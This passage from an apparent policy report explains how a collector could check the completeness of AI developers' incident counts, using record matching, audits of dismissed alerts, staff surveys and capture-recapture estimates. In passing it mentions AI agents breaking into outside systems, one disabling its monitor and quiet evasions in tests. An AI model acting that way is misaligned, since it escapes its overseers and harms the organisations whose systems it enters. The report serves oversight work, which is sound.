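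**Narrow thresholds** are harder to criticise, because every count needs a threshold. Norway leaves out leaks below 0.1 kg per second on the assumption that they can't cause a major accident, but Vinnem thinks this assumption may need some reconsidering. A company can also choose a low estimate of an event's size to keep it under the threshold. If the collector also receives the sizes of smaller events, it can check whether they cluster just below the threshold. With a threshold of $10,000, for example, nine incidents with an estimated cost of $9,000 to $10,000 and only one between $10,000 and $11,000 would be suspicious.

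**Moving work to contractors** lowers a company's incident count only if the reporting rules exclude contractors. API and the Norwegian regulator both include them, so an oil company can't lower its count this way. If an AI scheme had no similar rule for outside testers, Anthropic could argue that its break-ins should be counted as its testing partner's.

**Testing less** is the hardest to prevent, because it reduces the number of incidents during tests. But a fault that a test would have exposed may appear on a customer's systems, where the developer might never hear of it. Dividing incidents by test runs removes most of the advantage a developer gains from testing less. Publishing the number of runs beside the incident count would also let readers see when a developer has cut back on testing.

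### How a collector could find missing incidents

A collector can find omissions by matching individual events in a company's reports against other records. Comparing totals is not enough, because they can agree by chance. Gjertsen and colleagues describe an earlier study of tuberculosis deaths in two Norwegian registers from 1977 to 1989. The totals were close, but researchers who compared individual records found that the death register had missed about a third of the deaths and wrongly included about as many. For AI incidents, a collector could use notices to victims, customer complaints, insurance claims and the security logs of companies whose systems AI agents had entered.

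The ratio of serious to minor events can also reveal unreported events. Gjertsen and colleagues note that some formerly socialist countries in Europe have reported much higher rates of workplace death than western Europe but no higher rate of non-fatal injury. These countries probably missed most of the lesser injuries. A research network estimated that several countries around the Baltic recorded less than 10% to 20% of them. If most AI developers reported ten minor incidents for every serious one, but another reported four minor incidents and three serious ones, the collector should ask how that developer looks for minor incidents.

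An auditor can go further by reading a developer's own records, but a random sample of transcripts would contain very few incidents. If 50 incidents are spread over 5 million test runs, a sample of 10,000 runs will contain 0.1 incidents on average. Starting with the alerts that staff dismissed would be more efficient. If staff dismissed 400 alerts and the auditor finds three real incidents in a random sample of 100, that suggests about 12 among all 400.

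Reviewing dismissed alerts can't reveal incidents that set off no alert. To estimate how many of those there are, the auditor could run simulated incidents without warning the monitoring staff and see how many reach the developer's final count. If 14 of 20 do, the estimated completeness is 70%, but with only 20 trials the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Outside reviewers have found gaps in one developer's internal monitoring, so some real incidents may go unseen.

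Staff may know about events missing from official records. A confidential survey could ask whether they had seen an agent incident in the past year that nobody recorded. This would be more useful for checking a count than a general question about pressure. But developers' safety teams are small, and managers might guess who had answered. Norway gives an installation or contractor its own results only if at least 25 of its workers reply. An AI survey could use the same minimum and include contract workers, who may feel less secure about speaking up.

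A whistleblower can supply details that a survey lacks. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This would probably cover an employee who revealed that a developer had left a critical safety incident out of a compulsory report, but probably not one who revealed that it had left minor incidents out of a voluntary yearly count. A voluntary scheme would therefore need to protect such employees through its contracts with members.

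Affected organisations are the most independent source, because they don't rely on the developer to notice the event. Arnold and Llerena note that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. But outsiders see only the events that affect them, and they may not realise that an AI agent was responsible. They would not learn of an agent that disabled its monitor inside the developer's systems.

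### Estimating what nobody recorded

If two lists of incidents overlap, a collector can estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists first used this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. In the 1890s, the Danish biologist Petersen used it to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. A researcher catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later catches more. If 60% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 60% of all the fish.

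Suppose a developer reports 30 incidents and outsiders independently find 10, of which six are also on the developer's list. The developer recorded six of the ten incidents that outsiders found, so its list seems to be about 60% complete. The estimated total is:

30 × 10 / 6 = 50

The two lists together contain 34 different incidents (30 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 16 missing from both. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only six matches. With a 95% margin of error for the 60%, the total could be from about 34 to 114. The estimate is also sensitive to matching errors, and would rise from 50 to 75 if the collector missed two of the six matches.

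Norway's records of workplace deaths provide a real test of the method. The labour inspectorate recorded 171 deaths, the national death register recorded 141, and 98 were in both, so the estimated total was 171 × 141 / 98, or about 246. The two registers together held 214 deaths, so an estimated 32 were missing. When Gjertsen and colleagues checked two further registers, they found exactly 32 more. The exact match was partly luck, since a different pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, but the method clearly revealed a large gap.

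The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption is often wrong, because both lists tend to include conspicuous events. In the Swedish study, the official register included an estimated 79% of the injuries that led to a hospital stay, and the insurer's records included 84%. For injuries without hospital or specialist care, the figures were 70% and 39%.

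The next table divides the same 30, 10 and 6 incidents into conspicuous and quiet ones.

| | Developer's list | Outsiders' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous incidents | 8 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Quiet incidents | 22 | 5 | 2 | 55 |
| All incidents together | 30 | 10 | 6 | 50 |

The separate estimates for conspicuous and quiet incidents add up to 65, but the combined estimate is 50. Half of the incidents outsiders found were conspicuous, and the developer had recorded 80% of those but only 40% of the quiet ones. Its list therefore looked 60% complete, even though quiet incidents were far more common overall. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same problem in health research, where unequal chances of being recorded make lists overlap too much.

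A collector can reduce this error by making separate estimates for different kinds of incident, as in the table. The error can be small, as in the Swedish data, where separate estimates for the three levels of severity raise the total by less than 1%. But a break-in at a named AI company and a quiet evasion inside a test environment probably differ much more than those levels do, and a collector with only a few matches won't have enough to divide into groups.

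A third list would help because two lists can't show whether they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three for this reason. In AI, these could be the developer's own reports, reports from affected organisations, and incidents that government or independent testers find. Incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list would still be missed, so the estimate is best treated as a likely minimum.

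### What public AI incident databases could add

Public databases could serve as a second list, but they contain few near misses or incidents from developers' private tests. Most entries concern harm from AI systems in public use, such as fraud with fake videos or crashes of self-driving cars. The best-known database, the AI Incident Database, is a nonprofit project in which volunteers submit news stories and editors group those about the same event. It holds thousands of reports, and the OECD compiles a similar database.

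A collector would first have to pick out the entries that meet its own definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so this would take some judgement. The collector would also have to count events rather than news stories, since one famous break-in could produce hundreds of articles.

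The more serious problem is that many entries come from the developers themselves. When Anthropic publishes an incident, journalists write about it and volunteers add the articles to a database. Suppose that in the earlier example, the database contains the ten incidents that outsiders found and also copies the developer's other 24. It now has 34 incidents, 30 of them on the developer's list, and the estimate becomes:

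30 × 34 / 30 = 34

The estimate now equals the number of incidents already known. It misses the 16 that nobody recorded, so the developer seems to have omitted only the four that outsiders found. To prevent this, database editors could record who discovered each incident and when, and the collector could exclude any entry that began with the developer's own disclosure.

That would leave very few incidents at present. Outsiders prompted or made the first disclosure in three of the best-known cases of 2026: the Hugging Face breach, the incident during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and the break-ins by Google's Gemini. Three cases, each from a different developer, are far too few to estimate how complete any one developer's count is, or the industry's.

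The databases would be more useful for checking individual omissions. If an outsider's report describes an incident that is missing from a developer's return, the collector can ask the developer to explain, and one such case can expose a bad classification or a gap in monitoring. Affected organisations could help by submitting their own accounts to the databases, with dates and technical evidence, instead of waiting for press coverage.
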